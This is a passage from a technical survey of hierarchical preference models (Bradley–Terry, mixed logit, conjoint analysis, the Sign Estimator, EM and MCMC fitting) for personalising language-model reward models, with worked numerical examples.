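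Suppose one person chooses the warmer answer three times out of four. Fitting the model to her data alone would give a weight of 1.10 and a predicted 75% chance that she chooses the warmer answer, no matter how many comparisons she had made.

| Warmer answer chosen | Approximate weight on own data | Posterior mode | Posterior standard deviation | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 65% |
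| 9 of 12 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 67% |
| 36 of 48 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 72% |

Four comparisons change little, reducing the uncertainty only from 0.50 to 0.45. After 48 comparisons, the prediction is still 3 percentage points below her record.

The approximate weights in the table use the population's $p$ of 0.62, at which each comparison carries information of 0.235. The posterior modes correspond to slightly lower weights of 0.17, 0.38 and 0.70, because a person who leans strongly one way gives less information per comparison than the average person. Unlike in the normal model for ratings, the weight here depends on the data. Someone who picked the warmer answer 12 times out of 12 would have an infinite estimate from her own data, but her posterior mode is 1.20, which predicts that she picks the warmer answer 77% of the time.

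Her own data get half the weight when $n \times 0.235 = 1/\tau^2$, which happens at about 17 comparisons. The prior acts much like 17 earlier comparisons in which the warmer answer won 62% of the time. Adding these imaginary comparisons to the real ones gives predicted shares of 65%, 68% and 72%, within one percentage point of the exact figures. If the standard deviation across people were 1 instead of 0.5, her data would get half the weight after only about 4 comparisons. Nine warm choices out of 12 would then give the same estimate, 0.92, as 36 out of 48 did before, because for a given share of warm choices the mode depends on $n$ and $\tau^2$ only through their product.

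A developer may care less about the exact share than about which answer to show, and the equation for the mode gives a simple rule for choosing. The predicted preference switches to the cooler answer once her choices of it outnumber her choices of the warmer one by more than $2\mu/\tau^2$, which is 4 in this example. For a person who chooses the cooler answer three times out of four, the prediction therefore switches only after more than 8 comparisons. With a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 1, and choosing the cooler answer 3 times out of 4 is enough.

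### Features from a neural network

The features of a neural reward model are the numbers in its internal representation of the prompt and the answer, rather than named qualities like warmth. Its final layer computes the weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with the same $\theta$ for everybody.

The simplest way to make the model hierarchical is to freeze everything below the final layer and let that layer's weights vary by person. The features are then fixed, and the model is exactly the logistic regression with a prior described above. If training also changes the lower layers, the features change along with the weights, and the information formula holds only locally. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks.

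Eldagla and colleagues took the last-layer representation of a published reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and learned up to 20 combinations of its 4,096 numbers to use as features. Mixing these features into new combinations and adjusting everybody's weights to compensate leaves the rewards unchanged. An ordinary prior with equal, independent variances would therefore shrink people differently depending on an arbitrary choice of mixture. The researchers avoid this by penalising the size of each person's deviation in the original 4,096-dimensional space, which is the same for every mixture.

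Their penalty corresponds to a normal prior. Because they average the log-likelihood over all comparisons and the penalty over all people, a fixed penalty setting $\lambda$ implies a prior variance proportional to $1/(\lambda \bar n)$, where $\bar n$ is the average number of comparisons per person. The same $\lambda$ gives a prior variance 15 times smaller at 225 comparisons per person than at 15, so a $\lambda$ tuned on one dataset needs correcting for $\bar n$ before it is used on another. Eldagla and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out validation data.

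The alternative is to score every answer on a list of named attributes. *The Missing Coefficients* uses 29 attributes for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for short stories. Some are standard computed metrics, and a language model scores the others. The weights are readable, and one person's choices are enough to fit them, but the prior mean gives every attribute equal weight. Someone who has given no feedback therefore gets equal weights, whereas a hierarchical model would use the average of other people's tastes.

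With this many attributes, the direction of the comparisons matters as much as their number. Ten comparisons can inform at most 10 of 29 directions, and the likelihood adds no direct information to the prior about the rest. The method's uncertainty estimates are reasonably well calibrated. In simulations where choices followed the model and its prior, its 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons.

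Unfortunately, the method rescales each comparison so that its largest attribute difference is 1. It therefore treats a near-tie and a stark contrast as equally informative, which discards the $x^2$ in the information formula. A preference for something missing from the attribute list, such as dry humour, can appear only as noise or as a false weight on a correlated attribute.

### Effects for items, prompts and groups

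Psychologists and market researchers built random effects into paired-comparison models well before anyone compared chatbots, usually for a handful of items that everybody judged. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews this work and illustrates it with 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities in pairs, as places to spend a semester. London beat Paris by 186 votes to 91, with 26 students undecided. Items like these need no features. In a model that Böckenholt proposed in 2001, each item has an average reward, and each person has a normally distributed deviation for each item:

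$$r_{ui} = \mu_i + U_{ui}$$

The full version also has terms for known characteristics of the person, such as the languages a student speaks, and $U_{ui}$ covers the remaining differences. The students have 303 × 6 = 1,818 deviations, estimated from at most 15 comparisons per student. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which presents software for such models, gives all the deviations the same standard deviation, the counterpart of $\tau$.

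The personal term $U_{ui}$ matters even when estimating only the population average, because choices by the same person resemble each other and a model without the term treats them as independent. If 100 people from the warmth example make 48 comparisons each, treating their 4,800 choices as independent gives $\mu$ a standard error of 0.03. The correct figure is nearly 0.06 because the data contain only 100 people's tastes.

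Comparison data don't fully determine the covariance matrix of the deviations. Cattelan gives two such matrices for three items that would fit any comparison data equally well. In one, all three items have a variance of 1 and no correlation. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and two of the three pairs are positively correlated. Choices depend only on differences between items, and under both matrices the difference between any two items has a variance of 2. So an estimated correlation between liking London and liking Paris partly reflects the constraint the analyst imposed. The feature version avoids this problem if the answers people compare differ on every feature in enough combinations.

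Chatbot answers rarely recur, so a personal deviation for each answer would not help predict the next choice. An effect shared by all people is more useful where many people judge the same answers, as in Community Alignment. Adding this effect, $\eta_i$, to the reward of answer $i$ lets the model account for quality that the features miss, such as a factual error that everybody notices. Without $\eta_i$, the error lowers the weight on whatever features the faulty answer has. Fang and colleagues describe models that combine item effects with features, but these models leave out differences between judges because, they write, much of the statistical theory for those differences is still missing.

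A prompt can affect comparisons only by changing the weights, because any amount it adds to all its answers cancels out, as a generous judge's extra points do. For example, people may want warmth more when they ask about an illness than when they ask about a spreadsheet. The model can represent this with a deviation in the weight on warmth for each type of prompt.

People can also belong to groups, such as countries, which adds a level between the person and the population:

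$$\theta_u = \mu + \gamma_{g(u)} + \delta_u$$

Here $\gamma_g$ is the deviation of group $g$. The model shrinks each group toward the population and each person toward her group. Suppose that in the warmth example 0.15 of the variance of 0.25 lies between groups and 0.10 within them. Once the group averages are well estimated, a person needs about 43 comparisons before her own record gets half the weight, compared with 17 in the model without groups. Her group's average is a better starting estimate than the population's, so the model moves away from it more slowly. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) builds a similar tree out of orderings instead of weights. The root is a central order, each leaf is one assessor's order, and an order may leave two items unranked relative to each other.

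If nobody recorded who made each choice, the analyst has to infer groups from the choices themselves by fitting a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures notoriously hard to analyse. Two groups can be recovered for almost all parameter values when the data cover every pair among at least five items, but mixtures aren't identifiable in general.

### Clinicians who disagree

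Individual parameters can describe things other than taste. In modelling their polls, Wang and Zaman gave each person an engagement parameter that moves all of that person's choice probabilities toward 50%, with a hierarchical prior that shares information about it between people. They found that ignoring engagement makes popular items look less popular than they are and unpopular items more popular. Differences in engagement are differences in scale, and similar ones are central to the best-documented use of a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model for evaluating language models.

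Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, built MENTAT, a set of 203 questions about everyday psychiatric work, for testing language models. For 57 of the questions, about triage and documentation, they wanted answers on which competent clinicians could reasonably differ. Eight clinicians gave 657 sets of ratings, an average of 11.5 per question, in which they scored each of five possible answers from 0 to 100. The researchers then discarded the numbers and kept only the order, to remove each clinician's habits in using the scale. A single set of ratings yields up to ten comparisons, and, as with the pairs from one choice among four answers, these aren't independent. The model for clinician $a$ is

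$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)\big)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the shared score of answer $i$, and $\gamma_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are an offset and a slope for each clinician. Penalties pull the offsets toward 0 and the slopes toward 1, which does the work of the population prior.

The slope must lie between 0.5 and 2, so it is always positive and the shared scores rank the answers in the same order for every clinician. Opposite views on whether to admit a patient can enter the model only as noise or through the offset. The offset makes sense only if each pair has a fixed first member, since $\gamma_a = 1$ gives the first of two equally good answers a 73% chance of winning. The model partially pools how clinicians respond but completely pools their opinions about the answers. The researchers then drop the clinician terms and convert the shared scores into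 one set of probabilities per question, which they use as labels for testing language models. For that purpose they arguably need a single set of opinions, but this use of the hierarchy differs from predicting what one clinician would choose.

As a check, Lamparth and colleagues looked at how each model ranked the answer that the question's author considered best. The hierarchical model always placed it in the top three of five, while the plain Bradley–Terry model placed it last for at least one question. They call this "not an ideal metric", and it is a weak one, since they chose these questions because the author's answer is open to dispute. They also computed just the most probable parameter values, so the published probabilities have no margins of error, even though each is based on only about a dozen sets of ratings.

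## Random-coefficient choice models in econometrics and marketing

Economists and market researchers have long used the hierarchical model of choice to predict what people buy. They call it the *mixed logit*, or random-coefficients logit, because it is a logit model whose coefficients vary across people according to a distribution. Kenneth Train's textbook on choice models traces the first applications to two 1980 studies of demand for cars. Companies also wanted to know individual customers' tastes. Revelt and Train explain in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* that this helps a firm design products for particular customers and find groups with similar tastes.

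### Averaging over the population

If an analyst knew a person's weights $\theta$, the probability of her choosing answer $i$ from a set would be the Plackett–Luce probability. The mixed logit averages that probability over the population:

$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{\theta^\top \phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta^\top \phi_j}}\; f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $\phi_i$ holds the features of answer $i$ and $f$ is the distribution of weights across people. With two answers and a normal $f$, this is the hierarchical Bradley–Terry model averaged over people.

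The integral has no closed form, so economists simulate it. *Simulation-Based Estimation*, a set of lecture slides, describes drawing many weight vectors from $f$, computing the logit probability for each, and averaging the results. Suppose weights on formality have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and people compare two answers one unit of formality apart. The average probability of choosing the more formal answer is about 65%. The simulated figure is typically off by 3 percentage points with 100 draws and by 1 point with 1,000 draws.

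When the same person chooses several times, her weights stay the same, so the product of her choice probabilities goes inside the integral. In the formality example, a random person picks the formal answer twice in a row 51% of the time, but two strangers both pick it only 42% of the time, because one stranger's choice is no evidence of the other's taste.

Averaging over people also changes the predicted effect of adding an option. Suppose half of all people have a weight of 2 on formality and the other half a weight of −2. They split evenly between one formal and one casual answer, just as people with no preference would. With a second, equally formal answer, a standard logit with a weight of zero for everyone predicts that each answer gets a third of the choices, so the casual answer falls from 50% to 33%. The mixed logit predicts a fall only to 43%, because most people who prefer casual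 answers still choose the casual one.

### What a mixed logit can approximate

Economists like the mixed logit partly because McFadden and Train (2000) proved, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, that it can approximate the choice probabilities of any *random utility* model as closely as one likes, provided the model meets a few conditions. In a random utility model, each person gives each option a value and picks the option with the highest one.

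The conditions are mild. The attributes of the options and the characteristics of the people must lie in closed and bounded ranges, and the value must be a bounded, continuous function of them. The number of options in a choice must have an upper limit, no two options may look identical to the analyst, and ties must have zero probability. The proof approximates the true value by polynomials in the attributes, with the random weights as coefficients, and adds a little of the noise that produces a logit.

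A mixed logit can therefore reproduce the cyclic majorities that arise when people with consistent preferences disagree, but the theorem does not cover people whose own preferences are cyclic.

The theorem gives less support to everyday practice than its generality suggests. It allows any distribution of weights and lets the analyst add features until the approximation is good enough, whereas a normal distribution over a fixed list of features may be a poor approximation. McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem doesn't tell an analyst how to choose the distribution or how many terms to include, although they cite simulations in which fairly simple choices worked well. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that data can determine the parameters. If the features and the distribution described people exactly, with no random noise in their choices, the likelihood would keep rising as the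 weights grew and the estimates would never converge. McFadden and Train think this is rarely a problem in practice, because a real model always misses something.

### One person's weights

Once an analyst has estimated $f$, the mixed logit also gives a distribution for one person's weights, conditional on her choices:

$$g(\theta \mid \text{choices}) = \frac{P(\text{choices}\mid\theta)\, f(\theta)}{\int P(\text{choices}\mid\theta')\, f(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

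Train's textbook chapter *Individual-Level Parameters* (2010) covers the subject. When $f$ is normal, the formula is the posterior of the hierarchical Bradley–Terry model with the population mean and covariance fixed at their estimates, so it is a form of empirical Bayes.

The analyst can also use the simulated draws to estimate one person's tastes. Each draw from the population gets a weight equal to the probability that a person with those tastes would have made the observed choices, and the estimate is the weighted average of the draws. Suppose someone from the formality example has chosen the casual answer twice out of two. A draw of −1 gets a weight of 0.53 and a draw of 3 a weight of 0.002. The weighted average is −1.26, so two choices have moved her estimate from the population mean of 1 to well below zero. The estimate moves this far because the population standard deviation of 2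 is large. In the warmth example, where it was 0.5, two choices would barely have changed the estimate.

Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, interpret a person's estimated weights in two ways. They are the average weights of everyone who would make the same choices when faced with the same options. They also estimate the person's own weights, and converge to the true values as the number of choices grows. With a dozen choices, the first interpretation is safer, because two people with identical records get identical estimates even if their tastes differ.

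Huber and Train also tested whether the method of estimating the population distribution matters. Their data came from 361 households, each of which chose 12 times between four electricity suppliers that differed in price, contract length, type of company and rate plan. The method economists use finds the single most likely population mean and covariance. Marketing researchers use hierarchical Bayes, which also accounts for uncertainty about those values. Huber and Train fitted both to 11 choices per household and predicted the twelfth. The economists' method was right for 72% of households and hierarchical Bayes for 71%, against 25% for guessing. The two methods made the same prediction for more than 96% of households. With hundreds of people in the data, the uncertainty about the population is small compared with the uncertainty about each person, so the choice between the methods is mostly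 a matter of convenience.

### Conjoint analysis and short questionnaires

Market researchers collect data much like chatbot comparisons. In *conjoint analysis*, respondents rate or choose between descriptions of hypothetical products that vary in attributes such as price, brand and size. The analyst then estimates how much each attribute contributes to a person's liking for a product. Marketers call these contributions *partworths*, and they are the same as preference weights.

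Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, cite a survey of 1,062 commercial conjoint projects that found a median of 16 judgments per respondent. A product with eight attributes at three levels each has 16 partworths and an intercept, so a regression on one person's 16 judgments has 17 unknowns. Yet 54% of the projects used least squares. Allenby and Rossi (2003), in *Perspectives Based on 10 Years of HB in Marketing Research*, similarly report that a conjoint respondent rarely gives more than about 20 answers.

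Longer questionnaires would help if people answered them carefully, but fewer people respond to them, and there is evidence that their length biases the answers. Researchers could also fit one model for everyone, let tastes depend on age or income, or sort customers into a few types. Allenby and Rossi object that demographic variables are too broad to explain tastes in a particular product category, and call the idea of a few customer types "more a hope than a reality".

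Hierarchical Bayes came into use in marketing in the early 1990s, once computers could sample from a model's posterior instead of solving an integral with thousands of dimensions. Before that, the calculations were too difficult for all but the simplest models (Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch, 2005, *Hierarchical Bayes Models*).

Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, tested whether hierarchical Bayes could make questionnaires shorter. They randomly deleted some of respondents' answers to a full conjoint design and refitted the model as the number of answers fell. The model still recovered individual partworths when too few answers remained to estimate them by least squares.

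They also worked out how to divide a research budget between more respondents and longer questionnaires. A simple version of the problem uses the ratings model. With $N$ people who each give $n$ ratings, the variance of the estimated population mean is $(\tau^2+\sigma^2/n)/N$. If recruiting one person costs as much as $c$ ratings, this is smallest at

$$n = \sqrt{c\,\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

If recruiting a person costs as much as 25 ratings, and the noise variance is four times the between-person variance $\tau^2$, as in the earlier ratings example, each person should give 10 ratings. If $\tau^2$ were four times larger, 5 would be best. Lenk and colleagues likewise found that when tastes differ a lot compared with the noise in the answers, it is better to ask more people fewer questions. As with Barreto and colleagues' bound, this design suits learning about the population, not about any one person.

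Andrews and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true partworths. Each dataset had 150 consumers who rated 18 or 27 products with six attributes. Most of the datasets contained two or three segments of consumers with different tastes, plus some variation within each segment. The researchers fitted one regression to all consumers, a separate regression to each consumer, a hierarchical Bayes model with a normal population, and a *finite mixture*. The finite mixture estimates a few segments and gives each consumer an average of the segments' partworths, weighted by her probability of belonging to each segment. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated partworths over 128 datasets with two or three segments. "Noise" is the share of the variance in ratings that is due to noise. The true partworths had a standard deviation of 1.13.

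| Method | 5% noise | 35% noise | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for everybody | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| A regression for each person | 0.40 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Finite mixture | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Separate regressions were far better than a common one when there was little noise, but slightly worse when there was a lot. In the noisy case they still seemed to fit best, explaining 81% of the variance in ratings that were 35% noise. Both methods that share information between people were much better than separate regressions or a common one.

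Overall, the difference between hierarchical Bayes and the finite mixture was not statistically significant. The mixture did better on noisy data, and Andrews and colleagues weren't sure why. A plausible reason is that a normal prior pulls each person's estimate toward a single average, which can lie between segments, where there is almost nobody, and pulls harder when the data are noisy. The simulation also favours the finite mixture, since they built most of the datasets out of segments. Allenby and Rossi report that, in their experience, assuming a normal population gives large improvements over a finite mixture. Their experience is with real customers, but they are also advocates of the method.

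### Why one logit misses the average person

If people differ, complete pooling doesn't recover the average person's weights. In the formality example, someone with the average weight of 1 chooses the formal answer 73% of the time, but the population chooses it only 65% of the time. The gap arises because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%. A person with a weight of 3 picks the formal answer 95% of the time, 22 points more than the average person, while a person with a weight of −1 picks it 27% of the time, 46 points less.

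A logit fitted to these pooled choices gives a weight of 0.61 instead of 1. This weight correctly predicts a 65% chance that a stranger chooses the more formal of these two answers. But if the answers were three units of formality apart, it would predict that 86% of people choose the formal one, when the true share is 68%. The prediction is too high because about 31% of the population dislikes formality, and a wider gap makes them more likely to choose the less formal answer.

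With several features, the pooled model can also rank answers wrongly. Suppose everyone has a weight of exactly 1 on accuracy, while weights on formality still have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If each comparison in the data varies one feature by one unit, the pooled weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.61 for formality. If one answer is one unit more formal and 0.8 units less accurate than another, the average person prefers it by 0.2, and so do 54% of people. The pooled model scores it 0.19 lower than the other answer, because disagreement about formality shrinks the pooled weight on formality.

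The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the data. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) discusses a 2023 theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which shows that standard reward learning ranks answers by their *Borda count*, roughly the average rate at which an answer beats the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) has an example with two equally common types of user. One type gives two answers rewards of 6 and 1, and the other gives them 3 and 9, so the second answer has the higher average. Adding a third answer, which both types rate at 2, gives the first answer the higher Borda count. In another example from the same paper, 90% of a population slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive answer has the lower average reward but the higher Borda count.

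These examples assume that the average reward is the right target, which is disputable. A choice model estimates how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, but someone who nearly always picks the casual answer may be more decisive than others rather than have a stronger preference.

### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues show exactly how pooling distorts the average when the feature differences in the data are normally distributed. The pooled weights then point in the direction of a weighted average of everybody's weights:

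$$\hat\theta \propto \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[w(\theta)\,\theta\big], \qquad w(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_d\big[p(1-p)\big], \quad p = \sigma(\theta^\top d)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of one choice, so people whose choices are hard to predict get more weight than people with firm tastes. With normal feature differences, $w$ falls in inverse proportion to the size of $\theta$, so a person's contribution $w(\theta)\theta$ levels off but does not vanish. With one feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, a person with $\theta = 10$ has about twice the influence of a person with $\theta = 1$, while an unbiased average would give them ten times as much. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that in the limit the pooled estimate ignores the people who care most.

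Their alternative, the *Sign Estimator*, changes only the training objective. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood, it maximises the number of choices predicted correctly, meaning the number of comparisons with $\theta^\top d_j > 0$, so a confident mistake counts the same as a narrow one.

The method assumes symmetry, meaning that any deviation from the average person's tastes is as common as the opposite deviation. If the average person values two answers equally, everyone who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally far the other way, so the population splits in half. If the average person values one answer more, more than half the population prefers it. The majority therefore always agrees with the average reward, and a method that follows majorities recovers the right ranking. Any normal distribution of weights meets the assumption, including those in most mixed logits. The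 pooled logit remains biased even under symmetry.

Symmetry fails in the example that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate their method. Most people slightly prefer one answer, and a minority strongly prefers the other. If 70% favour the first answer by 1 and 30% favour the second by 10, the average reward favours the second by 2.3, yet the first wins 51% of comparisons. Methods that follow majorities pick the first answer, and so does the pooled logit. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Gölz and colleagues that no method can recover the average reward for every possible population.

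For linear rewards, multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the Sign Estimator finds the direction of the population mean but not its length. Shrinking individual estimates toward that mean would require estimating the length separately. The bound on the estimator's error, measured as an angle, falls inversely with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators. Maximising the number of correct predictions is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues replaced the step function that scores each prediction as right or wrong with a smooth curve, which they made steeper during training.

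Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini read a summary of each person's answers and estimated the probability that this person would prefer one chatbot answer to another. The researchers fitted weights to those probabilities and treated them as each simulated person's true weights. With 200,000 comparisons, the pooled logit's weights were 63° away from the true average, and the Sign Estimator's were 41° away. The estimated weights and the true average ranked the two answers differently in about 13% of comparisons with the pooled logit and under 8% with the Sign Estimator. The simulated people did not meet the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some departure from it. The Sign Estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between people.

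Aouad and colleagues also tried a method that uses information on who made each choice to sort users into groups, then fits a reward model to each group. It beat the pooled logit with two groups but did worse with three or five, and the Sign Estimator beat every version. The result is weak evidence about how a hierarchical model with a normal population would perform, because each user in the basic setup gave only five judgments and sorting users into a few groups is only one way to use identifiers. The test also relies on one language model's guesses about how people differ, and these guesses differed by only 10 percentage points on average between two people.

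### What anonymous choices can't reveal

We can estimate the average preference without knowing who made each choice, but estimating how much people differ is much harder. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in their survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that comparisons between two answers cannot identify the distribution of preferences when annotators differ, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues for collecting preferences over three answers at a time.

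In the formality example, a person with a weight of −2 chooses the casual answer exactly as often as a person with a weight of 2 chooses the formal one, however much the two answers differ in formality. Together they choose each answer half the time, as would two people who don't care about formality. In the population with a mean weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, 31% of people dislike formal answers. We can match each of them with someone who likes formal answers equally strongly, and replace both with indifferent people. In the new population, 62% of people are indifferent and 38% like formal answers, but the choice rates in every comparison are exactly the same as before. We therefore can't tell from an anonymous dataset whether nearly a third of users would be better off with the casual answer or none would.

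Anonymous pairwise choices do reveal the mean weight $\mu$. When two answers differ by only a small gap $x$ in formality, the more formal one wins about $1/2 + \mu x/4$ of the choices, whatever the spread of tastes. For linear rewards, the Sign Estimator likewise needs some comparisons between nearly identical answers. An analyst who assumes normally distributed weights could also estimate their spread from how the shares change at wider gaps, but that estimate would depend on an assumption the data can't check. Choices among three answers help because opposite tastes no longer cancel. With two formal answers and a casual one, two people with weights of 2 and −2 choose the casual answer 43% of the time on average, compared with 33% for two indifferent people.

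The results are more favourable for a population made up of a few types. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) considers two types of user, each with their own Bradley–Terry scores for the same $n$ items. The unknowns are $n-1$ scores for each type and the share of users who belong to the first, $2n-1$ in total. For each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of items, the data give the share of users who prefer one item to the other. Four items give 6 shares for 7 unknowns and five give 10 shares for 9, which is consistent with the five-item minimum for recovering two groups. There are exceptions even with five or more items, and Fang and colleagues report that Zhao and Xia gave an explicit counterexample in 2019. For instance, if two equally common types have exactly opposite scores, every pair splits evenly however many items there are.

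This changes when the analyst knows who made each choice and people choose more than once. In the original formality population, a person who faces the same kind of comparison twice makes the same choice 72% of the time. In the population where 62% of people are indifferent, this happens 62% of the time. Two different people agree 54% of the time in both populations. With two choices per person, the analyst can estimate the mean and variance of people's choice probabilities, and each further choice per person lets the analyst estimate one more moment of their distribution. With many varied comparisons per person, the analyst can estimate each person's weights directly or group people by their past choices. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies this setting, where known users each compare many pairs of items and users in the same cluster have the same scores.

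Raheja and Pochhi's claim therefore applies to Anthropic's HH dataset but not to PRISM or Community Alignment. It also applies to any dataset with only one judgment per rater, even if it records who the raters were.

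## Fitting the population and each person from the same data

The worked examples took the population mean $\mu$ and the between-person variance $\tau^2$ as given, but in practice an analyst must estimate both from the same sparse judgments that the population prior is meant to supplement. Nobody observes a person's true weights, and noise in each person's judgments makes people look more different than they are. Fitting methods differ mainly in how they remove this noise and how much computing they need.

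### Subtracting the noise

The *method of moments* needs little more than a spreadsheet. In the ratings model, the variance of people's averages is $\tau^2$ plus the mean sampling variance, so the analyst subtracts the second part:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_u (\bar y_u - \bar y)^2 - \frac1N\sum_u s_u^2\right\}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the mean of the $N$ people's averages. Each person's sampling variance $s_u^2$ comes from how much her ratings vary around her own average. In the earlier ratings example, averages of four ratings had a variance of 200 and a sampling variance of 100, which leaves $\tau^2 = 100$. Because a variance can't be negative, the formula replaces the difference with zero when it comes out negative by chance.

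The estimate of $\tau^2$ has a standard error of about $(\tau^2+s^2)\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$. In the example, this is 94 with 10 people, 28 with 100, and 9 with 1,000. With 10 people, the estimate is exactly zero in about 12% of datasets, even though people's true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points.

For a fixed total number of ratings, the standard error is smallest when each person gives $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ of them, the same number at which a person's own data get half the weight. With 400 ratings, the standard error would be 28 if 100 people gave four each, and about 36 if either 25 people gave 16 each or 400 people gave one each. The last design also requires the analyst to know the noise variance already, because one rating per person can't separate noise from taste.

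Choices between two answers cause a further problem. Someone who always chooses the same way has an infinite estimate, which makes the variance of the estimates useless. If all comparisons have the same feature gap, the analyst can instead use the share of times each person chose one kind of answer. In the warmth example, with four comparisons per person, the shares have a variance of 0.069 across people, of which 0.056 is sampling noise and 0.013 reflects real differences. Dividing the real part by $(p(1-p))^2$, the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average share, converts it into a variance of weights of about 0.23, close to the true 0.25.

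Four comparisons per person give little information about the spread. With 100 people, the standard error of the real part is 0.011, nearly as large as the real part itself. With 1,000 people, it is 0.003. If the feature gaps differ between comparisons, as they do in any real dataset, there is no single share to use, and the analyst needs the likelihood.

### Expectation–maximisation

The *expectation–maximisation* algorithm, or EM, starts from a guess at $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ and alternates between people and population. For choices, it usually relies on a *Laplace approximation*, which replaces each person's posterior with a normal distribution centred on its mode. One round with a single feature has two steps:

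1. For each person, find the posterior mode $m_u$ under the current prior, and the variance $v_u = 1/(I_u + 1/\tau^2)$, where $I_u$ is the information in her choices.
2. Set the new $\mu$ to the average of the modes, and the new $\tau^2$ to the average of $(m_u-\mu)^2 + v_u$.

The prior pulls the modes closer together than the true weights are, and the term $v_u$ restores the missing variance. The normal posterior is exact in the ratings example. If the analyst starts there with $\tau^2 = 25$ instead of 100, each person's data get a weight of 0.2, and the shrunken estimates have a variance of 8. Adding the posterior variance of 20 gives a new $\tau^2$ of 28. After ten rounds, $\tau^2$ reaches 72.

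Near the solution, each round of EM multiplies the error in $\tau^2$ by $1-w^2$ and the error in $\mu$ by $1-w$, where $w$ is the shrinkage weight. At a weight of 0.5, each round removes a quarter of the error in $\tau^2$. In the warmth example with four comparisons per person, the weight is 0.19, and reducing the error in $\tau^2$ tenfold takes more than 60 rounds. EM is therefore slowest when people have supplied little data, which is when partial pooling is most useful. Each round takes little compute, though, because it fits one small logistic regression per person, and the regressions can run in parallel.

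The Laplace approximation also biases the estimate of $\tau^2$ when people have made few choices. In the warmth example with four comparisons each, EM estimates $\tau^2$ as about 0.18 instead of 0.25, and adding more people does not correct this. This estimate implies that a person needs about 24 comparisons before her own data get half the weight, when the true figure is 17. Predictions are only slightly worse, since the expected error changes slowly with the weight. The bias fades as people make more comparisons and their posteriors come closer to normal.

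### Drawing from the posterior

EM ends with a single value of $\mu$ and of $\tau^2$. Full Bayes instead puts prior distributions on the population's parameters too, and computes a joint posterior for them and for everybody's weights. *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, or MCMC, does this by simulation. It produces a long series of draws whose frequencies eventually match the posterior. Allenby and colleagues set out the steps for a choice model:

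1. Draw each person's weights $\theta_u$, given her choices and the latest $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.
2. Draw $\mu$, given everybody's latest weights and $\Sigma$.
3. Draw $\Sigma$, given everybody's latest weights and $\mu$.
4. Repeat.

Steps 2 and 3 don't use the choices, because once everybody has a set of weights, the choices contain no further information about the population. These steps amount to estimating the mean and covariance of a list of known vectors. Step 1 is harder, because the posterior of a logit model isn't a standard distribution. A common solution is to propose a small random change to $\theta_u$ and accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior density to the old one, or always if the ratio is above 1. The integral with no closed form cancels out of the ratio. Because step 1 draws a value from each person's posterior instead of taking the mode, the drawn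 weights are as spread out as true weights would be, and no separate correction for shrinkage is necessary.

Allenby and colleagues illustrate the method with a bank that wanted to sell credit cards outside its home region. In telephone interviews, 946 customers each made between 13 and 17 choices between two cards that differed in two attributes, such as the interest rate and the annual fee. The model has 14 weights per person, so each round of the chain draws more than 13,000 individual weights and the 105 distinct entries of $\Sigma$. No customer saw every attribute, so nobody's 14 weights could all be estimated from their own choices alone. The researchers ran 20,000 rounds and judged that the draws had converged after about 6,000, when their average and spread stopped changing.

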